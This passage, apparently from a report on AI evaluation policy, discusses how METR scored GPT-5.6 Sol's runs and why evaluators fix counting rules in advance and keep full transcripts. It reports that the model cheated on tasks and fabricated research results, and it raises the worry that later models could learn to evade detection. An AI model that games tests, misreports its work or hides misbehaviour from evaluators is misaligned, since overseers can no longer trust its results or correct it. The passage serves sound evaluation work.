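These advantages depend on specifying before the test how to count the evidence. Suppose a framework required restrictions above a time horizon of 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, and above it if METR discarded those runs or counted them as successes. A developer that could choose among these methods after the test would keep most of its discretion.

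Evaluators still have reason to keep a detailed record. If METR had recorded only pass or fail after correcting for cheating, no one could have recalculated the horizon the other two ways. Labelling each run as an honest success, a failure or a success by cheating makes all three calculations possible, and keeping the full transcripts lets reviewers correct the labels. The decision rule can ignore most of this detail, as long as the developer has committed to the rule.

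Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret without a detailed record. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour. If later models showed much less of it, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to evade detection. METR says that distinguishing better behaviour from evasion requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release evaluations don't provide.
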